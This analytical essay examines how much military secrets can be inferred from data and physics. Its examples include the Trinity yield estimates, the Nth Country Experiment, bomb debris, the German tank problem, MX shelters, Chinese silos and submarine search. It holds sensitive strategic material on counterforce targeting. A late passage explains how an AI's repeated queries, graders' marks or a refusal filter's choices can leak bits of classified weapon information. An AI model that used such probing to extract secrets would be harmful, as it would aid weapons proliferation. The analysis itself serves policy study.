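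Geist's first reason is that some of the data may be false, perhaps because an enemy planted them. His second is that many different situations on the ground would fit the sensor reports, even if every report were true. More data rule out some of these situations, but each new report also has to be checked against all the others. Geist argues that the computation needed to find a situation that fits every report can grow faster than the available computing power. Lin repeats Geist's comparison to a bureaucracy in which each form requires further forms, so that approval may take centuries however hard the clerks work.

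An extra photograph can make a problem harder to solve. Suppose ten identical vehicles leave a base, and the finder saw a crew load a missile onto one of them. To follow that vehicle, the finder has to match the vehicles in one satellite photograph with those in the next. Two photographs allow 3.6 million ways to match ten vehicles, but efficient methods find the best match almost instantly, even for thousands of vehicles. A third photograph raises the number of combinations to 13 trillion and lets the finder check whether each vehicle's three positions form a plausible route. No known method for matching three or more sets at once in this way is fast in every case. Speed is essential because the vehicles will have moved again before a slow computation ends.

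Lin first replies that these results concern the worst case. If the ten vehicles are far apart and drive along separate roads, each has only one plausible position in the next photograph, so matching them is easy no matter how many photographs there are. For Lin, the question is whether the system's designer can safely promise a commander that the worst case will never arise. Knowledge of the terrain and of how the rival operates may justify that promise.

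His second reply is that a commander may not need the best possible answer. For many problems that are too hard to solve exactly, a much faster method finds a solution guaranteed to be within some factor of the best one, such as two. Lin warns that the guarantee no longer holds if its assumptions about the problem are wrong.

Neither reply helps against a good cipher. Its designers choose it so that nearly every random key produces a hard case, and decrypting with a nearly correct key usually produces gibberish. Vehicles, by contrast, give an analyst many easy cases because they have to use roads, stop for fuel and obey the laws of motion. Geist's argument is therefore weaker than the argument for computational security, though a rival can try to create hard cases, for instance by having all ten vehicles meet in a tunnel.

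Extra data doesn't necessarily leave the finder worse off, either. An analyst who can't process the third photograph in time can ignore it and use the first two. Some data also makes the computation easier. For example, a sensor that could read the serial number on each vehicle would remove the need for matching. Geist's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that collecting more of everything will produce a complete picture of a battlefield, but a finder with a narrower question may not need a complete picture.

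How useful an approximate answer is depends on what it is used for. If the software mistakenly swaps two of the ten vehicles, and every pair is equally likely to be swapped, it still has a four in five chance of correctly following the one with the missile. That would be excellent for deciding where to point the next satellite, but far too unreliable for a first strike, which has to find nearly every weapon. A solution within a factor of two of the best may be even less useful, because the factor measures how well the solution fits the data, and a solution that fits fairly well can still put the missile in the wrong place.

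## Inferring weapon designs from physics and test debris

A finder can study physics without intercepting anything, and physics is the same for everyone. If knowing physics could replace evidence about the rival, weapon designs would be among the hardest military secrets to keep. Several episodes from the history of nuclear weapons show how far this knowledge can take an outsider.

### The yield of the first atomic bomb

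On 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico, the United States exploded the first atomic bomb. The army kept secret the bomb's yield, which is the energy it released. In 1947 the army declassified photographs of the fireball, each marked with a scale and the time since the explosion, and the British physicist G. I. Taylor used them to estimate the yield.

The popular version of his calculation needs little more than a check of units. Suppose the energy E depends only on the density of the surrounding air ρ, the fireball's radius R and the time t. Energy has units of kg m²/s². Only the density contains mass, so it must appear exactly once, and since it brings in 1/m³, five powers of the radius are needed to leave m². Dividing by the time squared supplies the rest:

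E ≈ ρR⁵/t².

In one photograph, taken 25 milliseconds after detonation, the fireball's radius was 130 metres. With an air density of 1.25 kilograms per cubic metre, this gives an energy of 7.4 × 10¹³ joules, or about 18 kilotons of TNT.

Units alone cannot show whether the formula also needs a multiplier, such as a half or three. *The First Atomic Test* (Deakin, 2011) corrects the popular story by explaining that Taylor calculated the multiplier from theory. He had worked out the physics of such a blast in 1941, after the British government asked him what an atomic bomb might do. The multiplier depends on how air behaves at extreme temperatures, which Taylor was unsure about, so his paper *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion* gives results for four assumptions, ranging from 9,500 to 34,000 tons. He preferred 16,800 tons because the fireball's growth matched his equations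 so closely that the complications seemed to cancel out.

Taylor's figure leaves out the energy that escaped from the fireball as radiation, which he said he could not estimate. The official yield is 21 kilotons, so it was about 20 per cent too low. Someone who knew only that the yield lay between 100 and 100,000 tons could have used his method to narrow that thousandfold range to less than fourfold. But the public already knew more than that, because President Truman had announced in August 1945 that the Hiroshima bomb, which was of a different type, had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT.

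According to Deakin, the US army mildly admonished Taylor for publishing what he had deduced from its own unclassified pictures. But the army had supplied the scale and the times, and without them his knowledge of physics would not have been enough to do the calculation. An error in the scale would also have mattered a great deal, because the formula uses the fifth power of the radius. A radius 5 per cent too large makes the energy estimate 28 per cent too large.

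### The same explosion from its debris

The explosion also melted desert sand into a glass called trinitite, which trapped some of the bomb's remains. In 1945 chemists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, compared how much of the fuel had split with how much was left, and estimated a yield of about 18 kilotons. Their estimate had an uncertainty of about 20 per cent, even though they knew exactly what had gone into the bomb.

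*A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reports a new Los Alamos estimate of the test's yield, 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2. The most useful radioactive products of the explosion had decayed within months, but the stable atoms they turned into stayed in the glass formed by the blast and altered its natural composition by a few hundredths of a per cent. Instruments precise enough to measure such a small change became common only in the past decade or so. A table in *Revisiting Taylor and the Trinity Test* (2024) lists a yield of 22.1 kilotons from an earlier use of the method.

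The glass had contained this information since 1945, but extracting it took a new observation as well as better analysis. If a state hiding a weapon design lets a rival collect a physical sample, future instruments or analysts could therefore reveal what current ones cannot.

Poor assumptions can spoil an estimate made from a good sample. In *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026) measured four pieces of trinitite glass bought from a mineral dealer and estimated the yield at 9.1 kilotons, give or take 4.5. They assumed that the glass had trapped two elements in equal proportion, although one evaporates much more easily, and they acknowledge that this makes their figure too low. They consider it a reasonable estimate for the bomb's core alone, which produced about 14.5 kilotons.

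Two studies in the 1990s had used a different simple method and got 13 and 40 kilotons. Norman and colleagues point out that both assumed an area of debris about eleven times too large. Both also used a production figure for one radioactive element that was about nine times too high for this purpose. The two errors nearly cancel. An AI with better physics might have caught both, but someone who judged the method only by its results would have had little reason to suspect either.

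None of these estimates reveals much about how the bomb was built. Taylor's photographs would have looked nearly the same for any compact device that put the same energy into the air. Debris can show more, because some of it comes from the bomb itself.

### Three young physicists and a library

In 1964 the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The laboratory gave the task to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden later joined, and Pipkorn left. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has declassified about the project.

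They could use only published sources and unclassified technical help. They also had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. In April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they submitted their final design to a "hypothetical test". Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, said the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

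The three men had more than physics to work from. They knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the Second World War had not known. They had two decades of published research on explosives and nuclear reactors, and they knew which two types of bomb the United States had used in 1945 and which type had given the greater yields. Their report also lists possible security leaks in the laboratory and in print. The government has withheld the details and the list of sources, so outsiders cannot tell how much each clue helped. Frank put the three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.

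The laboratory's experts judged the bomb on paper, and nobody built or exploded it. No one tested whether a small country could produce the nuclear material, which remains the biggest obstacle. The report estimated that the necessary plants would cost $60 million and employ several hundred people. Frank argued that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because much of the skill in making weapons comes from practice.

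Three capable people with a good library could rediscover a first-generation nuclear weapon, and they thought their bomb was credible without a test. However, they could see "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, get much of their energy from joining light atoms and can be far more powerful than first-generation weapons.

### The *Progressive* case

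Twelve years later Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training and no access to classified documents, tried to work out the idea behind the hydrogen bomb. He wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. The US government sued to stop publication, and in March 1979 a judge issued a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information, and the magazine published the article in November.

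Morland had a great advantage over the bomb's inventors because he knew that the problem had a solution. He also read public documents, visited weapons plants and interviewed people who worked or had worked on the weapons. The Livermore rules were meant to exclude this kind of help. An expert who corrects a wrong guess, or even changes the subject, gives the questioner information that comes from the secret itself.

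The lawsuit revealed more, because it was evidence that the article was right. Suppose a reader thinks such an article is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that the government is ten times as likely to sue if it is right. News of a lawsuit then raises the probability that the article is right from 50 to 91 per cent. Even so, a month after publication the magazine printed corrections, based partly on material that emerged during the case. Nobody tested whether an engineer could have built the weapon from Morland's explanation of how it worked.

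The case is therefore weak evidence about what physics alone can reveal. It is better evidence of how hard it is to keep an idea secret when thousands of people have worked with it.

### Debris from the first hydrogen bomb

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, called Mike, in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955. Many people attributed the Soviet bomb to the espionage of Klaus Fuchs, the Los Alamos physicist whom the Venona messages had exposed.

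Hirsch and Mathews argue in *The H-Bomb* (1990) that the Soviets may have learned how to build a hydrogen bomb from the fallout of the American Mike test. They rely heavily on Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe wrote in 1952 that every important point of the 1946 hydrogen bomb program, which Fuchs knew about, had turned out to be wrong. The Americans had found the successful approach in 1951 through "a series of accidents", so Bethe thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviets had taken a similar course. But he told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent group could have inferred the central idea from Mike's debris, which had spread around the world.

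The United States gave British scientists some of the debris from the Soviet test of 1955, and the physicist Hans Bethe said that they told him in 1960 that it had given them the idea for their own hydrogen bomb. If his account is right, debris can reveal the principle of a weapon to people who do not yet know it. American scientists also learned from Soviet debris what kind of bomb the Soviet Union had tested in 1949, and that its test of August 1953 was not a true hydrogen bomb. The 1953 finding was easier to reach than the British one because the Americans already knew what debris a true hydrogen bomb would leave.

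Hirsch and Mathews admit they do not know whether the Soviets used the fallout. Carson Mark, who took over from Bethe at Los Alamos, doubted that anyone could have deduced Mike's construction from its debris, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. De Geer (1991), in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb*, takes a position between theirs. He argues that the clue Hirsch and Mathews emphasise would not have been enough, and proposes a second that would have made the design easier to work out. He supports this with measurements from a Chinese explosion in 1976.

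If De Geer is right, the debris may have contained enough information to infer the design, but an analyst would have had to measure the right things and then think of an arrangement that explained them. A superhuman analyst might need fewer clues, because it could work out what debris each of thousands of possible designs would leave. It would still need a sample fresh enough and large enough to measure.

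The Soviets may not have had a good sample of debris from Mike. A secret Soviet report by Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, describes work done between March and June 1954 as the country's first comprehensive study of fallout. Soviet scientists had caught debris from Mike only in March 1953, months after the explosion, and very little of it. In 1954 they were ready, but the debris in the air was about a hundred times thinner than they had expected. Their aircraft flew 390,000 kilometres to collect enough, and they could study two of the American explosions only because some of the flights were over China.

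Soviet participants said they had found the idea themselves. Andrei Sakharov, one of the bomb's principal designers, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague had collected fresh snow after the Mike test to look for traces of it, but that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. He dated the Soviet discovery of the crucial idea to the spring of 1954. *Soviet scientists speak out*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that his fellow designers Yuli Khariton and Yuri Smirnov also rejected Western claims about the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

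These men had an obvious interest in claiming the credit, but the dates partly support them. If Sakharov's date is right, the idea came while the first serious collection of debris was still under way, so the new samples had little time to prompt it, though an early result could have. Bethe's argument from coincidence is weaker than it looks, because two groups studying the same physics may reach the same answer by different routes. China developed a hydrogen bomb much faster than France did, and Bethe admitted he could not explain how.

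The Soviets may also have got the idea from a spy other than Fuchs. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claim in a book that another spy at Los Alamos passed it on, though historians quoted by the History News Network call the case sketchy. Either way, the size of the Mike explosion showed the Soviets, without any chemical analysis, that a much more powerful kind of bomb could be built and was worth continuing to look for.

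### What could be built and what was built

Suppose a weapon has 1,024 conceivable designs, all equally likely at first, and calculation shows that only sixteen would work. If the rival has a working weapon, the analyst's uncertainty about which design it chose falls from ten bits to four. Further calculation of which designs work cannot remove the remaining four bits. If only one design would work, a clever enough analyst could deduce it from physics alone, so the rival could not rely on keeping it secret.

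Knowing what rivals value may help analysts guess the design choices that physics leaves open, but such guesses are easy to get wrong. The Livermore physicists picked the harder of the two 1945 bomb types, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers of the experiment said that a real government might have cared more about quick results. When China tested its first bomb in October 1964, American intelligence had expected it to use plutonium, but the debris showed that it used uranium. Either material would have worked, so only evidence from China could show which one the Chinese had used.

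Fuchs's information was good evidence of what the Americans were planning in 1946, but a poor guide to what would work. Bethe thought the calculations that discredited the plan could have been done earlier, because the data they used were already available. A much better analyst might therefore have recognized that the stolen plan would fail. But some of the relevant physics came from new laboratory measurements, which showed that the plan's prospects were even worse than the calculations had suggested, so analysts need evidence about physics too. A country can collect this evidence without its rival's cooperation, which is the main reason designs are harder to protect than locations.

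Even a weapon's owner is often unsure how well it works. Before Trinity, the scientists who built the bomb ran a betting pool on its yield, and their guesses ranged from complete failure to 45,000 tons of TNT. They could predict an explosion from physics, but its size remained very uncertain until the test. An analyst who correctly guessed a rival's design today would be similarly unsure how well the weapon worked, and would also lack the rival's manufacturing and test records.

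Debris used to fill some of this gap. Edward Teller, a leading figure in the American hydrogen bomb program, later complained that when testing moved underground after the 1963 treaty, "that source of knowledge dried up completely". He exaggerated, since underground explosions still shake the ground and some leak gas, but the move deprived foreign analysts of most of the debris they had been collecting.

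### AI and classified designs

Pruet and colleagues warn that an AI able to rediscover technological secrets might suddenly expose information that protects the balance of power. They call for a better understanding of whether the United States can keep weapon designs secret indefinitely. A large amount of material is at stake, as the US Department of Energy alone had 128 guides in 2022 to what its staff must classify.

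One could repeat the Nth Country Experiment with an AI, but the test would have the same weakness as one based on old intelligence files, because the model's training data may include leaks, court filings and amateur reconstructions. If the model produced a workable design, it might have discovered the design itself or merely collected it from those sources. The distinction would matter less to a government worried about the spread of weapons, because a collected design would be just as dangerous.

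The public might never learn that an AI had inferred a nuclear weapon design, because American law treats such information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if they used only public sources. This is why the Livermore physicists needed security clearances to read their own work. Public evidence of what AI can do in this field will therefore probably remain much scarcer than for mathematics or code-breaking, and the lack of published successes is only weak evidence that AI cannot do it.

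Judging an AI's answers also risks leaking secrets. Each time an official who knows the secret marks an answer right or wrong, the mark can reveal up to one bit of information. Twenty marks could in principle pick out one possibility from a million, and an AI can ask far more questions than a person. The Livermore committee guarded against giving information away through reactions such as raised eyebrows for the same reason.

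AI companies face a related problem in deciding which questions their models should refuse. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a filter with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. If a filter blocked only statements that were secret and true, its refusals would confirm them, much as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* helped confirm Morland's article. A filter that blocks whole topics, including wrong answers, reveals less but also blocks more questions from students and historians.

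An AI that rediscovered a weapon design would help a state seeking its first bomb more than it would help an established nuclear power trying to understand a rival, though the new state would still have to obtain the nuclear material and build the weapon. The established power already knows how to make such weapons and most needs to learn how many its rival has and where they are.

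## Counting and locating an adversary's forces

Analysts can usually infer how many weapons a rival has more easily than where they are. Manufacturers have to keep track of what they make, and the total changes slowly, whereas a mobile launcher can move within a day.

### Serial numbers on captured equipment

During the Second World War, Allied intelligence had many contradictory reports on German arms production. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, recall that an analyst could find a report to support any level of output at any factory, and so chose whatever figure seemed reasonable.

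In early 1943 a group at the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured equipment. German manufacturers put serial numbers on tyres, engines, gearboxes and guns to trace faults and supply the right spare parts. British experts had already recorded the markings on about 2,000 tyres, mainly to identify the makers, but had too few people to study the serial numbers. The Americans worked out which letter stood for each month of manufacture. Dunlop's letters spelled "Dunlop Arbeit" backwards. The group could then see how far each maker's serial numbers had advanced from one month to the next.

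For early 1943 they estimated that Germany was making 175,500 tyres a month. German records later gave an average of 186,100 for that year, while other Allied methods had produced figures of 900,000 to 1.2 million. The results for tanks were similar:

| Tanks built per month | Earlier Allied estimate | Estimate from serial numbers | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
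| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate for June 1940 was 39 per cent too high, but the earlier one was more than eight times too high.

Shortly before the Allied landings in France in 1944, rumours spread that Germany was building large numbers of its new Panther tank. The analysts had only two Panthers to examine, but each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of the mould that shaped it. From these numbers they estimated how many moulds the factories had, and British manufacturers told them how many tyres a mould could produce. They concluded that Germany could have built 270 Panthers in February 1944, and the true figure was 276. The closeness was partly luck, because the analysts had to assume that the wheel factories were working at full capacity and estimate how many wheels were used for repairs.

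Wartime analysts could also trace a weapon to its factory. An inspector's stamp on the nozzle of a V-2 rocket that had fallen in Sweden led them to shells with the same stamp, and from those to a maker's code. Other stamps used with that code led to an older trademark, which identified the Polte works in Magdeburg. Evidence found after the war confirmed this. An AI could do this kind of cross-checking across millions of files. The British had the tyre markings before anyone had time to study them, which supports the view that analysts leave evidence unused.

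### What four serial numbers can show

Statisticians simplified this work into the German tank problem. A country has N tanks, numbered 1 to N. An enemy captures k of them at random, and the highest number on a captured tank is m. The task is to estimate N from k and m.

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the usual answer by working out how high m should be on average. There is also a quick way to reach their result. The k captured numbers divide the N − k others into k + 1 gaps: one below the lowest captured number, one above the highest and the rest in between. By symmetry, every gap has the same average length, (N − k)/(k + 1). To reach the highest captured number, one has to count k captured numbers and k gaps, so its average value is

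k + k(N − k)/(k + 1) = k(N + 1)/(k + 1).

Putting the observed m in place of this average and solving for N gives the estimate

N ≈ m + m/k − 1.

If the captured tanks have the numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60, the estimated total is 60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74. The formula adds the average gap in the numbers below the highest, here 14, to the highest number. The Panther analysts reasoned the same way. One maker's highest mould number was 77, and from about 20 tyres they estimated a total of about 80 moulds.

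The estimate of 74 is very uncertain. If there were 125 tanks, four random captures would still all have numbers of 60 or less about 5 per cent of the time, so 125 is a reasonable upper limit at the 95 per cent level. (A common shortcut, which ignores the fact that nobody can capture the same tank twice, gives 127.)

No analyst, human or AI, can narrow this range by studying the four numbers harder. For any given total, every set of four numbers is equally likely, so the captured set is 8.4 times as likely if there are 74 tanks as if there are 125, whoever calculates it. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) shows that only the sample size and the highest number carry information about the total, so replacing the 19, 40 and 42 with any other numbers below 60 would not change the range.

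Outside knowledge can narrow the range a great deal. Suppose an analyst starts by treating every total up to some very large number as equally likely. After seeing the four serial numbers, the analyst can be 95 per cent sure that there are no more than 159 tanks. If the analyst also knows from steel supplies that the enemy could not have built more than 100, that limit falls to 95 tanks and the median estimate falls from about 75 to 70. An analyst with a superhuman knowledge of German industry might have started with a much better prior than anyone in London had.

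More knowledge can also show that an assumption behind the estimate was wrong. If the numbering may not have started at 1, the lowest captured number matters as well. Clark and colleagues show that the estimate is then s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1, where s is the difference between the highest and lowest captured numbers. For the four tanks, s is 41 and the estimate drops from 74 to 67. Real tank numbers also had gaps. German factories often left the end of a block of 100 numbers unused when they changed a design, and the analysts discovered this only because their sample had too few numbers from the upper part of each block. The values below the highest captured number, which do not affect the estimate in the textbook problem, were useful for checking its assumptions.

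When the method failed, the cause was usually a wrong assumption about how the sample related to the total. Ruggles and Brodie report that it underestimated the production of assault guns by 71 per cent in 1942, because collectors in the field had concentrated on tanks. Estimates of the guns fitted to these vehicles were more accurate at the time, but nobody adopted them. The first V-2 report missed 1,230 rockets because the Germans had numbered their test models in a separate series. The analysts also estimated that Germany built 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944, when it probably built no more than 6,000. They had counted the components correctly, but the factories had run short of the sheet metal needed to assemble the bombs.

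An adversary who knew about the method could defeat it by drawing serial numbers at random from a very long list. This would be somewhat inconvenient, since the factory would have to look up each number to find out when it made the part.

### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

German factories revealed their production totals by accident, but in the late 1970s the United States planned a missile force whose total it would disclose deliberately, hiding only the missiles' positions.

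The US Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) traces the problem to the mid-1960s, when advancing technology suggested that fixed targets would eventually become vulnerable. The department chose to protect the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, by hiding it among many shelters. *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, describes a plan to move 200 missiles at random among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, spaced about a mile apart. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, so finding it would take log₂ 23, or about 4.5, bits of information. Finding all 200 would take about 905 bits, which a computer can store in the space of 113 letters, so a spy could have passed on every position in one sentence.

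Learning a missile's location would not have helped the Soviets for long, because the Air Force expected to be able to move all 200 missiles in about nine hours, according to a 1981 review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The ability to reshuffle the missiles also made the plan compatible with arms control. The United States would assemble missiles in the open, build the roads so that none could enter a cluster secretly, and fit each shelter with removable roof plugs so that Soviet satellites could look inside and count. The Air Force could then shuffle the missiles again and restore the full 4.5 bits of uncertainty about each one's location.

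The scheme depended on making an empty shelter look, sound and weigh the same as a full one. The plan called for simulators indistinguishable from a real launcher. A transporter would carry either one, each weighing about 500,000 pounds, and conceal it while crews moved it in and out of shelters. DSIAC states that the evaluation of the scheme found no negative features, but GAO's review lists how to mask the remaining differences between the two loads as an open design question.

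Even a tiny difference between a real launcher and a simulator could have been dangerous. Suppose a sensor reported a missile in 55 per cent of its readings beside a real launcher and in 50 per cent beside a simulator. One reading would be almost worthless. But if the errors were independent, about 1,500 readings beside the right shelter would on average raise the probability that it held the real launcher from 1 in 23 to 99 per cent. At one reading a minute, that would take just over a day. Success would depend more on collecting enough readings than on the analyst's intelligence, though a better analyst might be the first to notice the difference.

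GAO described planted sensors as a threat to the scheme. The public would have had free access to the land outside the fences, and the law might not have allowed guards to search for sensors there or seize them. The Air Force considered asking for a law against such devices, or for control of all land within 150 feet of a shelter or a road between shelters. It also preferred sites at least 200 nautical miles from a border, partly to make it harder to use sensors from abroad.

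Leaking just one of the 4.5 bits needed to locate each missile would have ruined the scheme. Suppose an attacker could destroy 3,000 shelters. Without any information about positions, it would destroy about 130 missiles on average, and the other 70 could fire back with 700 warheads. If one bit per missile told the attacker which half of its cluster each missile was in, it would have to hit at most twelve shelters per missile, or 2,400 in all, and could destroy every missile. A flaw in the design of the simulators would have been the worst kind of leak, since it would have appeared in all 200 clusters.

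Nobody found out whether the deception would have worked. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Reagan announced on 2 October 1981 that at least 100 MX missiles would go into existing silos instead.

### Silos in the Chinese desert

In the summer of 2021, researchers outside government found three large fields of missile silos under construction in northern and western China. Using commercial satellite photographs, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies identified about 120 sites near Yumen, and Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found another field near Hami. Together the three fields contain more than 300 silos. The builders had covered the work with large domes, which hid the construction but made the sites easy to recognise because they were spaced about three kilometres apart in a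 regular grid.

Finding the silos did not show how many held missiles. In its annual report on China's armed forces, published in December 2025, the US Department of Defense estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them. It did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the figure came from photographs of crews loading missiles, intercepted messages or informants. The figure is also a minimum, so the true number could be 110 or 250.

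A closed silo looks much the same from above whether or not it holds a missile. The best photographic evidence would come from the few hours when a crew lowers a missile into place, and if no satellite photographs the silo then, there may never be another chance. A more intelligent analyst might find indirect signs in pictures of closed silos, such as heavier traffic or more guards at some of them, but only if China treats loaded and empty silos differently.

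It also takes far less information to specify how many silos are loaded than to specify which ones. If there are 300 silos, specifying the number loaded takes at most about eight bits. If exactly 100 are loaded and all combinations are equally likely, identifying the loaded ones takes about 271 bits. An informant at headquarters could reveal the total in one sentence without knowing which silos are loaded.

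An attacker might not need the 271 bits, because silos cannot move and it could target all 300. At two warheads per silo, that would take 600 warheads, compared with 200 if it knew which silos were loaded. Lewis suggested in 2021 that China might be planning a shell game like the one the United States had considered for the MX missile.

### Submarines after a sighting

A submarine can hide in far more places than a missile in a shelter can. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment considered submarines as an alternative to shelters for the MX missile in *Small Submarine Basing of MX*, a chapter of a 1981 study.

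Suppose a searcher detects a submarine and then loses it. At 5 knots (nautical miles an hour), the submarine could be anywhere within 5 nautical miles of where it was lost after an hour, and within 120 after a day. The larger circle covers about 45,000 square nautical miles, more than the area of England. Locating the submarine to within one square nautical mile takes about 6 bits of information after an hour and more than 15 after a day. A captain who realises the submarine has been detected may also speed up. At 20 knots, the circle after a day would be sixteen times as large.

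These figures assume that the submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle. In practice it has to avoid shallow water, and its captain may have habits that an AI could learn from earlier patrols.

Speed matters more than cleverness in the search that follows. Suppose aircraft can search 1,000 square nautical miles an hour and never miss a submarine in the area they cover. They can search the whole circle only if they start within about three hours of the sighting, because otherwise it grows faster than they can search it. AI could help by recognising the first detection sooner and sending the aircraft at once. Destroying everything in the circle would be no easier, because covering it after a day would take at least 1,600 warheads if each could disable a submarine within 3 nautical miles.

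Public evidence that AI can find submarines is scarce. Lin quotes several analysts who warn that cheap sensors and machine learning may soon expose them, but these warnings are forecasts, not reports of detections. No published trial appears to show an AI system finding a missile submarine on patrol, though a navy that had succeeded would have strong reason to keep the result secret.

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast. The 2030s would then see a century's worth of progress, before the last of the planned Columbia-class submarines first went to sea. This is a thought experiment, not a prediction, and the factor of ten is an assumption. But it draws attention to how much noise a submarine makes, a secret that lasts much longer than its position. Construction largely determines that noise, and the navy then has to live with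 it for decades. If sensors improve in that time, a submarine that was safe at its launch could become easy to follow.

The submarine's owner can respond, as Edward Geist argues in the book that Lin reviews. It knows its own boats better than the finder does and can test countermeasures against simulated attacks. Geist expects AI to help the hider more than the finder. The owner's advantage is incomplete, though, because it can measure its boats' noise without knowing how well the rival's newest sensors can detect it.

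Doubt about whether submarines can stay hidden could be dangerous even if none is ever found. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that nuclear states are more likely to use AI in risky ways when they lose confidence in their ability to strike back after an attack. He also notes that people often overrate new technologies. A government that wrongly believed a rival's AI could locate its submarines might fear losing them and hand some launch decisions to machines.

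### Finding every launcher

A disarming attack requires getting every position right, which is even harder with 100 launchers than with the twelve submarines considered earlier. If a finder is 99 per cent sure of each position, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of all 100, the finder would have to be 99.99 per cent sure of each.

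Even perfect knowledge of the launchers' positions would not guarantee that an attack destroyed them all, because some weapons fail. Suppose each attacking warhead works 85 per cent of the time, and the attacker sends two at each launcher. The chance of destroying any one launcher is almost 98 per cent, but the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 10 per cent.

A single intercepted set of orders could reveal the position of every hidden force at once. A hider does better to keep information about the positions in separate systems, so that one mistake is less likely to expose them all.

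An attacker would also have to know that its confidence was justified. An AI might assign 99.99 per cent confidence to each launcher's location, but showing that it was wrong no more than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 trials without an error. The attacker could run such trials on its own launchers, whose positions it knows, but the results might not hold for a rival's launchers because the rival may hide them differently.

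## Secret programs and evidence that fits more than one explanation

An attacker searching for missile launchers knows what a launcher is, but analysts who find an unusual building in a rival's desert may not know its purpose, and several explanations may fit everything they can see.

Two explanations are indistinguishable if they predict exactly the same evidence. If A and B are the explanations and E is the evidence, this means that

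P(E | A) = P(E | B)

for everything that E could have turned out to be. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, even for a superhuman analyst, so the evidence cannot favour either explanation. Most real explanations differ at least slightly in what they predict, and slight differences can add up, as they might have done for sensors beside the MX shelters. But a sensor can take 1,500 readings of a shelter, while a secret program happens once and leaves a limited number of traces. Much depends on how far the predictions differ, and on whether anyone has thought of the right explanation.

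### A submarine that experts thought impossible

In 1969 people walking along the river Neva in Leningrad saw a small, streamlined submarine at a shipyard known for diesel boats. American naval analysts first took it for another diesel boat, but Herb Lord, an experienced photo interpreter, realised it was nuclear-powered. NATO named it the Alfa. Near the assembly area, analysts also noticed a section of hull that reflected light strongly, unlike any they had seen before.

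Lord concluded that the hull was titanium, which is lighter than steel and not magnetic, so a titanium submarine would be harder to detect. He went back through years of reports and found more shiny hull sections, in Leningrad and at a second yard in the far north. He also found changes to the assembly halls, unusual railway cars and rising production of titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal.

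Many metallurgists thought this was impossible. Welders have to shield hot titanium from the air, usually with argon gas, and the experts did not believe anyone could do that for huge hull sections in a dirty shipyard. One of them presented dozens of published formulae to prove that titanium alloys dissolve in sea water. A few people suggested that the Soviets had covered ordinary parts with aluminium paint, perhaps to mislead foreign observers.

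Some of the evidence favoured titanium over these alternatives. Ordinary submarine steel turns almost black after a long time outdoors, so sections that stayed bright were evidence against steel, though not against aluminium paint. But paint would not explain why the first boat took seven or eight years to build instead of the usual one or two, and a yard struggling with a difficult metal might well take that long. Informants also described trouble welding titanium.

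Lord retired after almost eight years of argument and died without persuading the navy. Gerhardt Thamm, who took over the case in 1978, had several thousand reports screened for mentions of titanium. Two panels of outside experts remained mostly unconvinced, but naval intelligence eventually overruled them and was right about the hull. In March 1979 sensors recorded an Alfa moving at more than 40 knots underwater. The head of the command that builds the US Navy's ships wrote that the intelligence had saved $325 million in new torpedo designs.

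Analysts could probably have used the evidence to settle the question years earlier. A 1971 CIA study had already concluded that the Soviets could shape and weld heavy titanium plates, which answered the main objection. The greater obstacle was that experts had thought a titanium hull very unlikely before they saw the clues. If the clues together were 1,000 times as likely with a titanium hull as without one, someone who started with even odds would have become almost certain of titanium, but an expert who started at 1 in 100,000 would still have given it only a 1 per cent chance. A superhuman analyst might have started with a better estimate, because it could have read everything that Soviet metallurgists had published.

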